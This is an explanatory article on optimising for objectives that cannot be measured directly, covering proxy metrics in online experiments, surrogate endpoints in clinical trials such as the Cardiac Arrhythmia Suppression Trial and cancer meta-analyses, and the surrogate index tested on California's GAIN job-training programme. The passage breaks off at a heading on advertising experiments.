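# Optimising for an objective that cannot be directly measured: choosing a proxy, testing it, and the limits of counterfactual estimates

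## What it means to optimise for something that cannot be measured

Designers usually build a learning system by choosing a number and adjusting the system until the number improves. A recommender system chooses posts to raise clicks, and a lender tunes its scoring model to lower defaults. Often the number is not quite what the designer wants. A social media company wants people to find its service worth using next year, but the data it has are this week's clicks. Similarly, a doctor wants a patient to be alive in five years but has only a blood test to go by.

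The true objective is the outcome the designer cares about, and a proxy (in medicine, a surrogate) is the measurable quantity that stands in for it. The designer adjusts a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. "Approve every applicant with a score above 600" is a policy, and so is a ranking algorithm with hundreds of terms. To optimise is to search the available policies for one that scores well on the proxy. This works only if the policies that do well on the proxy also do well on the true objective.

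Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) write in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* that a good criterion must capture an organisation's long-term objectives while using only metrics that a short experiment can measure. These two requirements conflict for several different reasons.

### Why the objective goes unmeasured

Sometimes the outcome can be measured, but only after the decision has to be made. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects what 26 experts from online platforms and universities know about this problem. Its standard case is a company that changes its ranking algorithm and wants to know the effect on daily active users six months later, but has only seven days of data on clicks, likes and comments. The company could wait and measure the effect directly, but a platform with more than ten million monthly users runs 10,000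 or more experiments a year and cannot delay each decision by six months.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and D'Amour (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, note that long-term metrics react slowly and are also so noisy that they are hard to estimate in a short experiment. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) gives a simulated case in which the long-term metric improves, but by too little to distinguish from noise. This can happen when the metric counts something users rarely do. A bigger experiment helps, but Kohavi and colleagues point out that detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users.

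Other outcomes can be measured immediately, but doing so is expensive. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare unlabelled work by AI models and human experts on 220 tasks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At nine comparisons per task, scoring one model takes 1,980 comparisons, or about a working year of one expert's time. So they also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, but they still recommend using human graders.

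Checking whether a response is helpful or factually accurate takes careful human work, so OpenAI similarly trains a reward model to predict human preferences and optimises for its predictions instead.

The outcome of an action that nobody took cannot be measured, even with more time or money. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether machine learning could improve on its loan officers' decisions. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the company could check the model's decision by looking up whether the borrower repaid. But when an officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, the company could not check the model's decision because there was no repayment record.

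Suppose the officers refused 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the model would have approved 100 of those 300. Anywhere from none to all of those 100 might have defaulted. Ten times as many records of the same kind would still leave the outcome unknown for a tenth of applicants. Only lending to some of these people, or making an assumption about them, would narrow the range.

Finally, people may not agree on what they are trying to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes fairness as an essentially contested construct, with several theoretical understandings that depend on context and sometimes conflict. One lender might take fairness to mean equal approval rates for different groups, and another might take it to mean equal approval for people equally likely to repay. Both can measure their rates precisely and still disagree about whether the same set of loans was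 fair. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are really about values, even though they appear to be about formulas. Experiments cannot settle them, and someone must choose the objective before any method can test a proxy for it.

Real objectives tend to combine these problems. For example, the quality of a chatbot's answer takes a lot of effort to check, and it also depends partly on what one thinks answers are for.

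### Three questions about a proxy

"Is this a good proxy?" sounds like one question, and it hides at least three:

- Does the proxy track the objective across cases? Do the people who click more also tend to stay?
- When an intervention moves the proxy, does it move the objective as well?
- Does the relation survive when somebody maximises the proxy, searching through policies for the one that scores highest?

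A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Three more terms help explain why a proxy that tracks the objective may not be useful for intervening on it.

The treatment effect of a change is the difference between the outcome with the change and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. If a user was shown the new feed, there is no record of what she would have done with the old one, just as a lender that refuses a loan can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

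A randomised experiment can estimate the average effect of a change, though not its effect on each person. The experimenter assigns each person to the new version or the old one at random, as if by flipping a coin. With enough people, the two groups have nearly the same mix of ages, habits and other traits, including ones nobody recorded, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the change. Technology companies call this an A/B test.

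Without random assignment, two variables may correlate because a third, called a confounder, influences both, even though neither causes the other.

### A clickbait change, worked through

Suppose half of a platform's users have a lot of free time. They click 10 times a week, and 80% of them are still using the service six months later. The other half have little free time. They click twice a week, and 40% of them stay. An analyst who fits a straight line to these users finds that 8 more clicks a week go with 40 percentage points more retention (the share of users who stay), or 5 points per click.

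Now the company considers putting more clickbait in the feed, which would add 3 clicks a week for everybody. The regression predicts that retention will rise by 3 × 5 = 15 points. But people find the clickbait tiresome, and the change cuts retention by 5 points in both groups.

| Users | Clicks before | Retention before | Clicks after | Predicted retention | Actual retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
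| Much free time | 10 | 80% | 13 | 95% | 75% |
| Little free time | 2 | 40% | 5 | 55% | 35% |
| All | 6 | 60% | 9 | 75% | 55% |

The prediction misses by 20 points and has the wrong sign. Free time is the confounder, because it leads people both to click more and to stay longer. The analyst measured the difference between busy people and idle people, then used it to forecast how the same people would respond to a change in the feed. Adding free time to the regression would not fix the forecast, because within each half everybody clicks the same amount, and the data include no one whose clicks rose while her free time stayed the same.

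Rerunning the regression after the launch would not expose the error either, because the change drove some users away without altering the relationship between clicks and retention across users. Users with 13 clicks now stay at a rate of 75% and users with 5 clicks at 35%, a gap of 40 points over 8 clicks, which is still 5 points per click.

A randomised experiment would show 55% retention in one group and 60% in the other if it ran for six months. If the company stopped it after a week, it would correctly show 3 extra clicks, but the team would again have to multiply by 5 to estimate the effect on retention. Randomising prevents bias in the estimated effect on clicks, but it can't correct an error in a conversion rate taken from another source.

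Whether increasing a proxy also increases the objective depends on what caused the increase. Another change might add the same 3 clicks by surfacing posts that people are glad to have read, and raise retention. The experts in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that a surrogate index, a prediction of the long-term outcome from short-term proxies, performs well only among experiments of the same class. An index learned from notification experiments could therefore badly mislead a team working on ranking. The experts also expected observational data from platforms to be confounded, and gave free time as an example of a cause.

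*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes such a reversal in an experiment at Facebook, which gave a random group of users a ranking function with fewer quality terms. Switching off the terms for "clickbait" and "adsfarm" had the biggest impact. After one month these users were more active by most metrics, with impressions up around 0.4%, but after two years they were less active overall.

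Most product changes probably don't behave this way. Most of the workshop participants did not think sign reversals were a common concern, and they thought the public literature overstates them because a reversal makes a better story. But they named changes to content quality signals as one area where reversals do occur, and clickbait is clearly a matter of content quality.

Conversely, a proxy can track individual cases badly and still be useful for judging interventions. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes a team at Meta whose true outcome, revenue net of customers who never pay, takes 60 days or more to settle. The team had a model that predicted this outcome immediately. Its predictions for individual cases agreed on direction but failed the checks on precision. Across 22 past experiments with 27 test versions, however, the treatment effect on the prediction tracked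 the eventual effect on revenue well: the slope was 0.98, and 23 of the 27 effects had the same sign. (Meta altered the figures somewhat for confidentiality and says the qualitative conclusions hold.) Darmon and colleagues judged the proxy safe for deciding whether a change helps or hurts, but unsafe for deciding by how much.

### When somebody maximises the proxy

So far the company has evaluated one change at a time. Optimisation compares many candidates and keeps whichever scores highest, which can break a relation between the proxy and the objective that was reliable in ordinary use.

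*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger flow of human drivers. The true objective is to cut total commuting time. The proxy is average speed, which is a sensible choice because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes when cars drive as people typically do. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down, and commuters ended up worse off than under the ordinary driving policy.

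In their explanation, a proxy is something that correlates positively with the true objective over the situations and actions that some base policy produces, here ordinary driving. The two can therefore differ by any amount in situations that ordinary driving rarely or never reaches. If average speed is higher in one of those situations, maximising average speed will steer the cars towards it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that even if a proxy M correlates positively with the target V in some reference set of cases, the policy with the highest expected M among all those available may not have the highest expected V. This does not mean that every proxy becomes harmful when optimised, or that stronger optimisation always lowers V. The result depends on the measure, the environment and the available policies. Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one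 when it becomes a target, is therefore a useful warning, but it predicts poorly what will happen in a particular case.

A proxy can pass the test of past interventions and still fail when a team optimises for it. One participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described a case of "metric gaming". Across a series of past experiments, engagement after 7 days correlates with engagement after 60 days. A team then tries to raise the 7-day figure by sending users a notification every 7 days. The figure goes up, but the reasons it used to correlate with the 60-day figure no longer apply. The past experiments were sound, but none of them included an intervention like this.

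### Which evidence bears on which question

Observational data, which an analyst can use to predict the long-term outcome from short-term proxies, provide direct evidence of whether a proxy tracks its objective. Using them to estimate the effect of an intervention requires further assumptions, most importantly that every confounder has been recorded.

For interventions, the best evidence comes from randomised studies that last long enough to record both the proxy and the true outcome. Examples include clinical trials with survival data, long-running platform experiments and collections of past experiments. Statisticians also have a formal surrogacy condition, which holds when the treatment gives no further information about the outcome once the proxy and background variables are known. Logged data can help too, through off-policy estimators, which use records made under an old policy to estimate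 how a new one would have performed. They can estimate effects only on outcomes in the log, so a log with clicks but no retention data can be used to estimate the effect on clicks but not on retention.

It is harder to test whether a proxy still tracks the true objective after being maximised, because the policy to be tested does not exist until someone has done the maximising. Mathematical results give conditions under which the true objective must hold up or may collapse. Experiments with a simulated true objective let researchers follow both quantities during optimisation, but the researchers chose that objective themselves. Audits and incident reports from deployed systems concern real objectives, but they can reveal a divergence only where someone measured something besides the proxy.

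## Clinical trials: when a surrogate outcome misleads

For decades, medical researchers have run randomised trials that record both a surrogate and the outcome it stands in for. In the best-known case, the treatment improved the surrogate but increased deaths among patients.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, the heart's main pumping chamber may produce extra beats by contracting before it has had time to fill. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the usual reasoning that these beats pump too little blood and can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the chamber quivers instead of pumping. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) also describes extra beats as a risk factor for cardiac death after a heart attack, and irregular rhythms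 as a predictor of death independent of how weak the chamber is. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats.

The trial tested whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. Its 27 centres began enrolling in June 1987, with a target of 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the entry criteria: a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and at least six extra beats an hour. Doctors first gave patients the drugs openly and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, without anyone knowing who had which. Selecting patients this way made the drugs almost certain to improve the surrogate.

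In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them had died. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the final count, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
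| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All | 63 | 26 |

Of the patients given the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those given placebo. Most of the extra deaths came from irregular heart rhythms, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent. The investigators could not explain how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

A doctor would have struggled to notice the extra deaths without a placebo group. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after a year, against 95% on placebo. That is one extra death for every 20 patients treated, among people who had recently had a heart attack and whose heart traces now looked better.

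Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the result especially surprising because these patients had only a moderate risk of dying from an irregular rhythm. Perhaps sicker patients would benefit. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators narrowed enrolment to 4 to 90 days after a heart attack, to find people more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They stopped that part early in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

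*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that doctors later applied the result to patients with cardiomyopathy (disease of the heart muscle) and other conditions without direct evidence for them. A finding of harm, like a finding of benefit, may not hold for patients unlike those studied.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice also published a formal definition of a surrogate. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate, Y for the true outcome and f for a probability distribution. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, express the definition as

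f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(Y | Z) = f(Y).

In words, the treatment leaves the surrogate alone exactly when it leaves the true outcome alone, so a test for an effect on S is also a test for an effect on Y. Prentice proposed to check this through four conditions:

- f(Y | Z) ≠ f(Y): the treatment affects the true outcome.
- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
- f(Y | S) ≠ f(Y): the surrogate predicts the true outcome.
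- f(Y | S, Z) = f(Y | S): for anyone who knows the surrogate, the treatment carries no further information about the true outcome.

The last of these is the surrogacy condition, here without background variables. To see why it matters, average over the values of S:

f(Y | Z) = ∫ f(Y | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS.

Under the surrogacy condition, the first term inside the integral becomes f(Y | S), so the treatment can affect Y only by changing S. If the treatment does not change S, the second term becomes f(S), and Z disappears from the right-hand side. For the heart drugs, the condition would mean that two patients with the same number of extra beats had the same prospects whether or not they took flecainide. The condition fails if flecainide damages the heart in some way other than by changing the number of extra beats.

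A treatment can change S without changing Y, even when patients at the same level of S have the same risk of the outcome in both arms. Buyse and Molenberghs construct an example with 500 patients in each arm and three levels of S, at which 20%, 50% and 80% of patients have the outcome. The three levels contain 50, 300 and 150 patients without treatment, and 150, 100 and 250 with it. Although the treatment shifts patients from the middle level to the other two, 280 patients in each arm have the outcome.

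The surrogacy condition is also hard to verify. Buyse and Molenberghs tested it using data from a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys sight. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on an eye chart by six months, and the true outcome was losing at least three lines by one year. The drug turned out to be harmful, with 47 of 87 patients on interferon losing at least three lines by one year, against 39 of 103 on placebo.

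If the surrogate captured all of that harm, patients with the same result at six months should have fared equally well in both arms. Among patients who had not lost two lines by six months, 9 of 40 on interferon and 9 of 65 on placebo went on to lose three. Among those who had, 38 of 47 on interferon and 30 of 38 on placebo did. After adjustment for the surrogate, the remaining effect of the drug was not statistically significant (P = 0.34), but this doesn't show that it was zero. A small trial often has too few patients to detect a remaining effect, even when the surrogate is poor.

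Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin therefore proposed in 1992 to estimate how much of the effect the surrogate explains. If b is the treatment's effect on Y, and b_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for S, then

proportion explained = 1 − b_S / b.

In the eye trial b was 0.66 and b_S was 0.36 (both log odds ratios), so the surrogate explained 45% of the effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from −30% to 435%. Ten times as many patients would have narrowed it to between 22% and 75%, but few trials are that large. Buyse and Molenberghs point out that a precise estimate of this percentage requires a precise value of b, and anyone who had that would not need a surrogate.

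The "proportion" isn't really a proportion either, because it can exceed 100%. For normally distributed outcomes on a standard scale, it equals the correlation between S and Y within each arm, divided by the ratio of the treatment's effect on Y to its effect on S. With a correlation of 0.9 and a ratio of 0.6, it is 150%.

Comparing patients with the same surrogate value also undoes some of the benefit of randomising. Someone who kept her sight for six months on a harmful drug may have had healthier eyes to begin with than someone who kept it on placebo. Frangakis and Rubin's principal stratification avoids this problem by grouping patients according to both what S would be with the treatment and what it would be without it. Treatment doesn't change which group a patient belongs to, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is fair. A principal surrogate is one for which the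 treatment has no effect on Y among patients whose S it would not change.

The analyst can observe only one of the two values for each patient. They have to infer the other from baseline measurements or assumptions, and they cannot fully check that inference with the trial's own data.

### The surrogate paradox

Even a surrogate that meets these criteria can give the wrong sign for a treatment's effect on the outcome. Suppose that in half the patients a treatment raises the surrogate S by 3, and each unit of S adds 1 to the outcome Y. In the other half, it lowers S by 1, and each unit of S adds 5 to Y. On average, the treatment raises S by 1 but lowers Y by 1.

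| Patients | Change in S | Change in Y per unit of S | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +3 | 1 | +3 |
| Second half | −1 | 5 | −5 |
| Average | +1 | 3 | −1 |

Raising the surrogate S improves the outcome Y for every patient, and the treatment affects Y only through S. The treatment raises S by 1 on average, and each unit of S raises Y by 3 on average. An analyst who multiplied these averages would forecast a gain of 3 in Y, but average Y falls by 1.

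*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) traces work on this surrogate paradox back to Chen, Geng and Jia in 2007. VanderWeele showed in 2013 that the paradox can arise in several ways. A treatment may have a harmful direct effect on Y that outweighs its benefit through S, which might explain the heart drug results. A confounder may make S and Y correlate, as free time does in the clickbait example. Or the treatment may raise S mostly in people for whom S has little effect on Y, as in the table.

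S is a principal surrogate in this example, because a patient whose S did not change would have no change in Y either. If the trial also recorded which half each patient belonged to, S would satisfy the surrogacy condition with that background variable included, as a surrogate index requires. An analyst could then forecast each half separately and get the right answer. The analyst can't do this if nobody has recorded the difference between the halves, or knows that there is one.

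*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of conditions, from Parast and colleagues, that rule out the paradox. Higher S must go with higher Y in both arms. The treatment must shift the whole distribution of S upwards, not just its average. Among patients with the same S, the treated must do at least as well as the untreated.

If everyone in the example starts with an S of 10, treatment raises half of them to 13 and lowers the other half to 9, so it does not shift the whole distribution upwards. Researchers could see this from S alone. But checking how treated patients fare at a given S requires data on Y under the new treatment, and the point of using a surrogate was to avoid waiting for those data. In practice, researchers have to assume that the relation between S and Y in earlier trials still applies.

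### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed separating the association between S and Y among patients in the same arm from the size of the treatment's effect on Y relative to its effect on S. In the eye trial, the association was very strong, with an odds ratio of 18.5. The ratio of the effects was 0.94, which looks excellent, but its confidence interval ran from 0.20 to 3.15. They concluded that validating a surrogate takes very large trials or a meta-analysis of many related trials.

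In a trial-level analysis, the analyst plots each trial's effect on the true outcome against its effect on the surrogate, fits a line, and reports R², the share of the variation in effects on the true outcome that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean that the effect on the surrogate perfectly predicted the effect on the true outcome. Both effects come from randomised comparisons, so traits that make some patients both healthier and higher on the surrogate cannot produce the relation. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* notes that VanderWeele considered this perhaps the most promising of four approaches to evaluating surrogates. Tripuraneni and colleagues apply a similar idea to 307 A/B tests at a technology company.

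A surrogate's correlation with survival across trials can be quite different from its correlation across patients. Before operating on some cancers, doctors give drugs or radiation to shrink the tumour, and a pathologist then checks the removed tissue for living tumour. *Standardizing pCR/MPR Assessment in NSCLC After Neoadjuvant Therapy* reports that lung cancer patients with no living tumour in that tissue live substantially longer, but that treatments producing more such patients do not consistently lengthen survival in proportion. One possible reason is that patients with less aggressive tumours both respond better and live longer. In rectal cancer, the researchers quoted in The ASCO Post's *Reevaluating Pathologic Complete Response as a Surrogate for Survival in Rectal Cancer* found no trial-level correlation between complete response and survival.

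Trial-level analysis has weaknesses too. Nobody assigns trials at random to have large or small effects on the surrogate, so trials with large effects may also differ in the drug, the disease or the care patients received. Chance error in each trial's estimates makes the relation harder to estimate, and there may be only a dozen trials. Recent reviews of cancer screening reached different conclusions about whether advanced-stage cancer is a suitable surrogate for cancer deaths, as Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026) note in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*.

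### How well cancer surrogates predict survival

Cancer researchers have used this method more than most. Their usual surrogates are progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or spreads or the patient dies) and response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount). The true outcome is overall survival.

The broadest review, *Objective response rate and progression-free survival as surrogates for overall survival* by Shahnam, Hitchen and colleagues, analysed 675 late-stage trials published between 2010 and mid-2022, with 350,112 patients in total. Drugs' effects on progression-free survival accounted for 38% of the variation in their effects on overall survival (R² = 0.38), while effects on response rate, which is based on tumour shrinkage, accounted for only 10% (R² = 0.10).

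Progression-free survival was a better surrogate in some cancers, with an R² of 0.72 in melanoma and 0.70 in pancreatic cancer. Across types of treatment, R² ranged from 0.40 for targeted drugs to 0.56 for chemotherapy, so even the lowest value was slightly above the pooled figure. This is probably because the relation differs between types of treatment, so a single line through all the trials fits none of them well.

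Newer reviews of single drug classes suggest the same. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in randomized clinical trials testing antibody-drug conjugates* (2025) covers 25 trials of drugs that attach a cell poison to an antibody, and gives an R² of 0.79 for progression-free survival and 0.47 for response rate. A review with the same main title covers 61 trials of immune checkpoint inhibitors, which block signals that restrain the immune system. The R² for progression-free survival was 0.74 when patients also had chemotherapy and 0.58 when they had the inhibitors alone. When they had the inhibitors with other treatments, every surrogate tested had an R² between 0.01 and 0.22. A team that applied the relation from the chemotherapy combinations to these other combinations would have been close to guessing the effect on overall survival.

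Estimates from smaller subgroups need more caution. *Heterogeneity of progression-free survival surrogacy by sex in randomized trials testing immunotherapy* reports an R² of 0.77 for men and 0.31 for women across 20 lung cancer trials. But the trials included 7,528 men and only 3,008 women, and noisier estimates for women would lower the R² for women even if the underlying relation were the same.

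How high R² has to be is a matter of judgement. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* gives the thresholds of Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care. The institute considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower confidence limit of the correlation is at least 0.85 (an R² of 0.72), and invalid if the upper limit is 0.70 or less. For the antibody drugs, the lower limit of R² was 0.66, so even this strong result does not qualify as highly reliable. The review still concludes that progression-free survival adequately supports accelerated approval of these drugs.

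Some researchers instead calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a survival benefit. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* calculates it for 18 trials in patients whose cancer has spread to only a few places. The threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.79, or a 21% reduction in the rate of progression or death. In trials that admitted patients with up to five tumours, the effect had to be much larger, with a threshold of 0.58.

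### The case for using surrogates anyway

Trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive take a lot of resources. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, call this a powerful incentive to find designs with fewer patients, shorter follow-up and lower costs. Using a surrogate can save a lot, because treatments often affect it more than the true outcome. Suppose a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.6 for progression (the surrogate) and 0.8 for death (the true outcome). By the standard formula, a trial with two equal arms and an 80% chance of detecting the effect needs about 120 progressions or about 630 deaths, and the progressions happen sooner.

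Earlier access to a drug matters a great deal to a patient who may not live to see the survival results. Regulators have largely accepted this argument. *Pathologic Complete Response and Survival in Rectal Cancer* reports that 71% of US cancer drug approvals between 2006 and 2022 relied on surrogates.

Overall survival can also mislead, because patients in the control arm may switch to the new drug or another effective one when their disease progresses, which can hide a real benefit. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* makes this point about prostate cancer. Treatments given after progression do not affect the time to progression, so a low R² may partly reflect what happened to patients after the surrogate was recorded, and the surrogate may be better than it looks.

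Some surrogates are well supported by evidence. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reports a median R² of 0.92 for disease-free survival (the time until cancer returns or the patient dies) in colon cancer that has not spread to distant organs. Requiring survival data for every new drug for this cancer would delay treatment and add little certainty. In metastatic colorectal cancer, the median R² for progression-free survival was only 0.55.

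Critics doubt that relying on surrogates is usually worth the risk. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* cites an analysis in which surrogates saved relatively little time, and a review in which only 14% of cancer drug approvals based on surrogates were followed by evidence of longer survival. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* found that of 28 trials with a surrogate as the main outcome, 11 showed some improvement in survival, 7 showed a statistically significant improvement in survival, and 5 showed better quality of life.

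The remaining drugs may still prolong life, because a trial with enough patients to detect slower progression often has too few deaths to detect a modest gain in survival. But patients are taking these drugs, with their side effects and costs, and only longer follow-up or another trial can show which ones prolong life.

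## Predicting long-term outcomes from observational data

Trials that record the true outcome often finish too late to help with the decision. But an organisation running a short experiment may have years of older records showing how people with similar early results fared later. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions under which combining the experiment with these records can be used to estimate a long-term effect.

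### Two samples and three assumptions

The method uses two groups of people. In the experimental sample, the analyst knows each person's treatment status, short-term proxies and background variables such as age, but not their long-term outcomes. In the observational sample, the analyst knows each person's proxies, background variables and long-term outcomes, but not whether they had the treatment.

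A school authority deciding on class sizes might have data like this. Its experiment gives maths and reading scores for children in small and large classes, and older records link the scores of past pupils to their earnings as adults. The analyst then takes three steps:

1. In the observational sample, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the proxies and background variables. This prediction is the surrogate index.
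2. Use the model to predict the long-term outcome of everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treatment group.

If the model is linear and the experiment is randomised, this amounts to multiplying the treatment's effect on each proxy by that proxy's regression coefficient and adding the results. Suppose small classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Among past pupils, each extra maths point goes with $100 more in yearly earnings, and each extra reading point with $150 more. The estimated effect of small classes on yearly earnings is 4 × $100 + 2 × $150 = $700.

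The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold:

- Unconfounded treatment: among people in the experiment with the same background variables, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: Prentice's surrogacy condition holds for all the proxies and background variables together.
- Comparability: people with the same proxies and background variables have the same distribution of long-term outcomes in both samples. The observational sample must also cover every combination of these variables that occurs in the experiment.

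Comparability is the assumption that a relation learned in one population, period or class of interventions also holds in another. Athey and colleagues note that researchers had relied on it for years but rarely stated it.

The earlier clickbait forecast was a surrogate index with a single proxy, and adding proxies can help. In a similar example from Athey and colleagues, an analyst learns from informative advertisements how clicks relate to purchases, then uses clicks on another advertisement to predict its purchases. If that advertisement is clickbait, it gets clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would probably make the forecast more accurate, because people who were tricked into clicking tend to leave quickly.

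### Why the data cannot confirm surrogacy

To test surrogacy in the class-size example, an analyst would compare the earnings of adults who had the same test scores but went to classes of different sizes. Neither dataset allows this, because the experiment doesn't record adult earnings and the older records don't include class sizes. Small classes might make children more persistent, a trait that employers reward but maths and reading tests don't measure. The true effect would then be more than $700, but both datasets would look the same as if it were $700.

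Athey and colleagues prove that, with data like these, the three assumptions together have no testable implications. They also show that if the outcome can take any value and the analyst drops surrogacy but keeps the other two assumptions, any treatment effect is consistent with the data.

It might seem enough to argue that the treatment affects the outcome only through the proxy, which statisticians call full mediation. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a counterexample. Let T be 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else, and let U be a trait that nobody has recorded and that is independent of T. Suppose

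S = T + U and Y = S + U.

The treatment affects Y only by changing S. But anyone who knows both S and T can work out that U = S − T, and so

E[Y | S, T] = S + (S − T) = 2S − T.

Among people with the same S, Y is lower by 1 for those who were treated, so surrogacy fails. For example, T could be job training, S early earnings and U ability. As in the eye trial, treated and untreated people with the same S already differed before treatment. Here, an untrained worker has more ability than a trained worker with the same early earnings.

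An analyst who learned the relation between S and Y from untrained workers would find that Y = 2S. Training raises S by 1, so the analyst would forecast that it raises Y by 2. It actually raises Y by 1, because Y = T + 2U. Randomising the training doesn't prevent this error.

### The job-training test

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a programme whose long-term results they already had. Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN) helped welfare recipients in California find work in the 1980s, and researchers had randomly assigned people to it in several counties. Unemployment insurance records gave their quarterly employment and earnings for the next nine years.

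Athey and colleagues used Riverside, with 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 controls, as the experimental sample and set aside its long-term outcomes. The observational sample was 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and they ignored which of these people had been in the programme. The proxies were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters, and the true outcomes were average employment and earnings over all 36 quarters.

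The Riverside experiment found that the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares this with two estimates an analyst could have made earlier. For the simple estimate, the analyst takes the average effect so far and assumes that it will last.

| Quarters of data | Simple estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
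| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The simple estimate was much too high for years because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index came close to the full experiment's result after six quarters. For earnings, it gave a gain of $239 a quarter, compared with $249 in the full experiment and $327 from the simple estimate.

Athey and colleagues report that using six quarters of employment data would also have made the standard error of the employment estimate 35% smaller. Based on the rounded standard errors in their results, 0.6 points for the index and 1.2 for the experiment, the reduction appears to be about half. The index is more precise because it averages predictions, which exclude the variation in later employment that the proxies cannot explain.

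This precision can be misleading, because a weak proxy can produce a narrow confidence interval. If the proxies explain only 10% of the variation in the outcome, the predictions vary much less than the outcome does, and the standard error can fall by about two thirds. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe had seen this on their platforms, and warned that such intervals ignore any remaining confounding.

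Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could test assumptions that users of the index normally have to take on trust. Among people in Riverside with the same proxies and background variables, they compared those in the programme with those outside it. When the proxies covered one quarter, employment over the nine years was still 5.2 points higher for those in the programme, so the surrogacy assumption clearly failed. When they covered six quarters, the difference was only 0.4 points, well within what chance could produce.

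Comparability failed even with six quarters. People in Riverside had average employment about 1.1 points lower than similar people in the other counties, a difference too large to put down to chance. The index may still have come close because a gap that is the same at every level of the proxies lowers average employment equally in the treatment and control groups, so it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one average from the other.

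If either the surrogacy or the comparability assumption is dropped, the data are consistent with both serious harm and large benefits. Employment is either 0 or 1 in each quarter, which limits how large the effect can be. Even so, the employment effect could be anywhere from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points if only surrogacy is dropped, and from −7.6 to +19.4 if only comparability is dropped.

The test was demanding in one way, because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find while the other counties put more weight on training. It was easy in other ways, because all four counties ran versions of the same programme in the same state, and the six quarters used as proxies made up a sixth of the 36-quarter outcome. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough and three would not. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have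 matched long-term results, so that later studies of similar programmes can reuse them.

### Observational estimates against an advertising experiment

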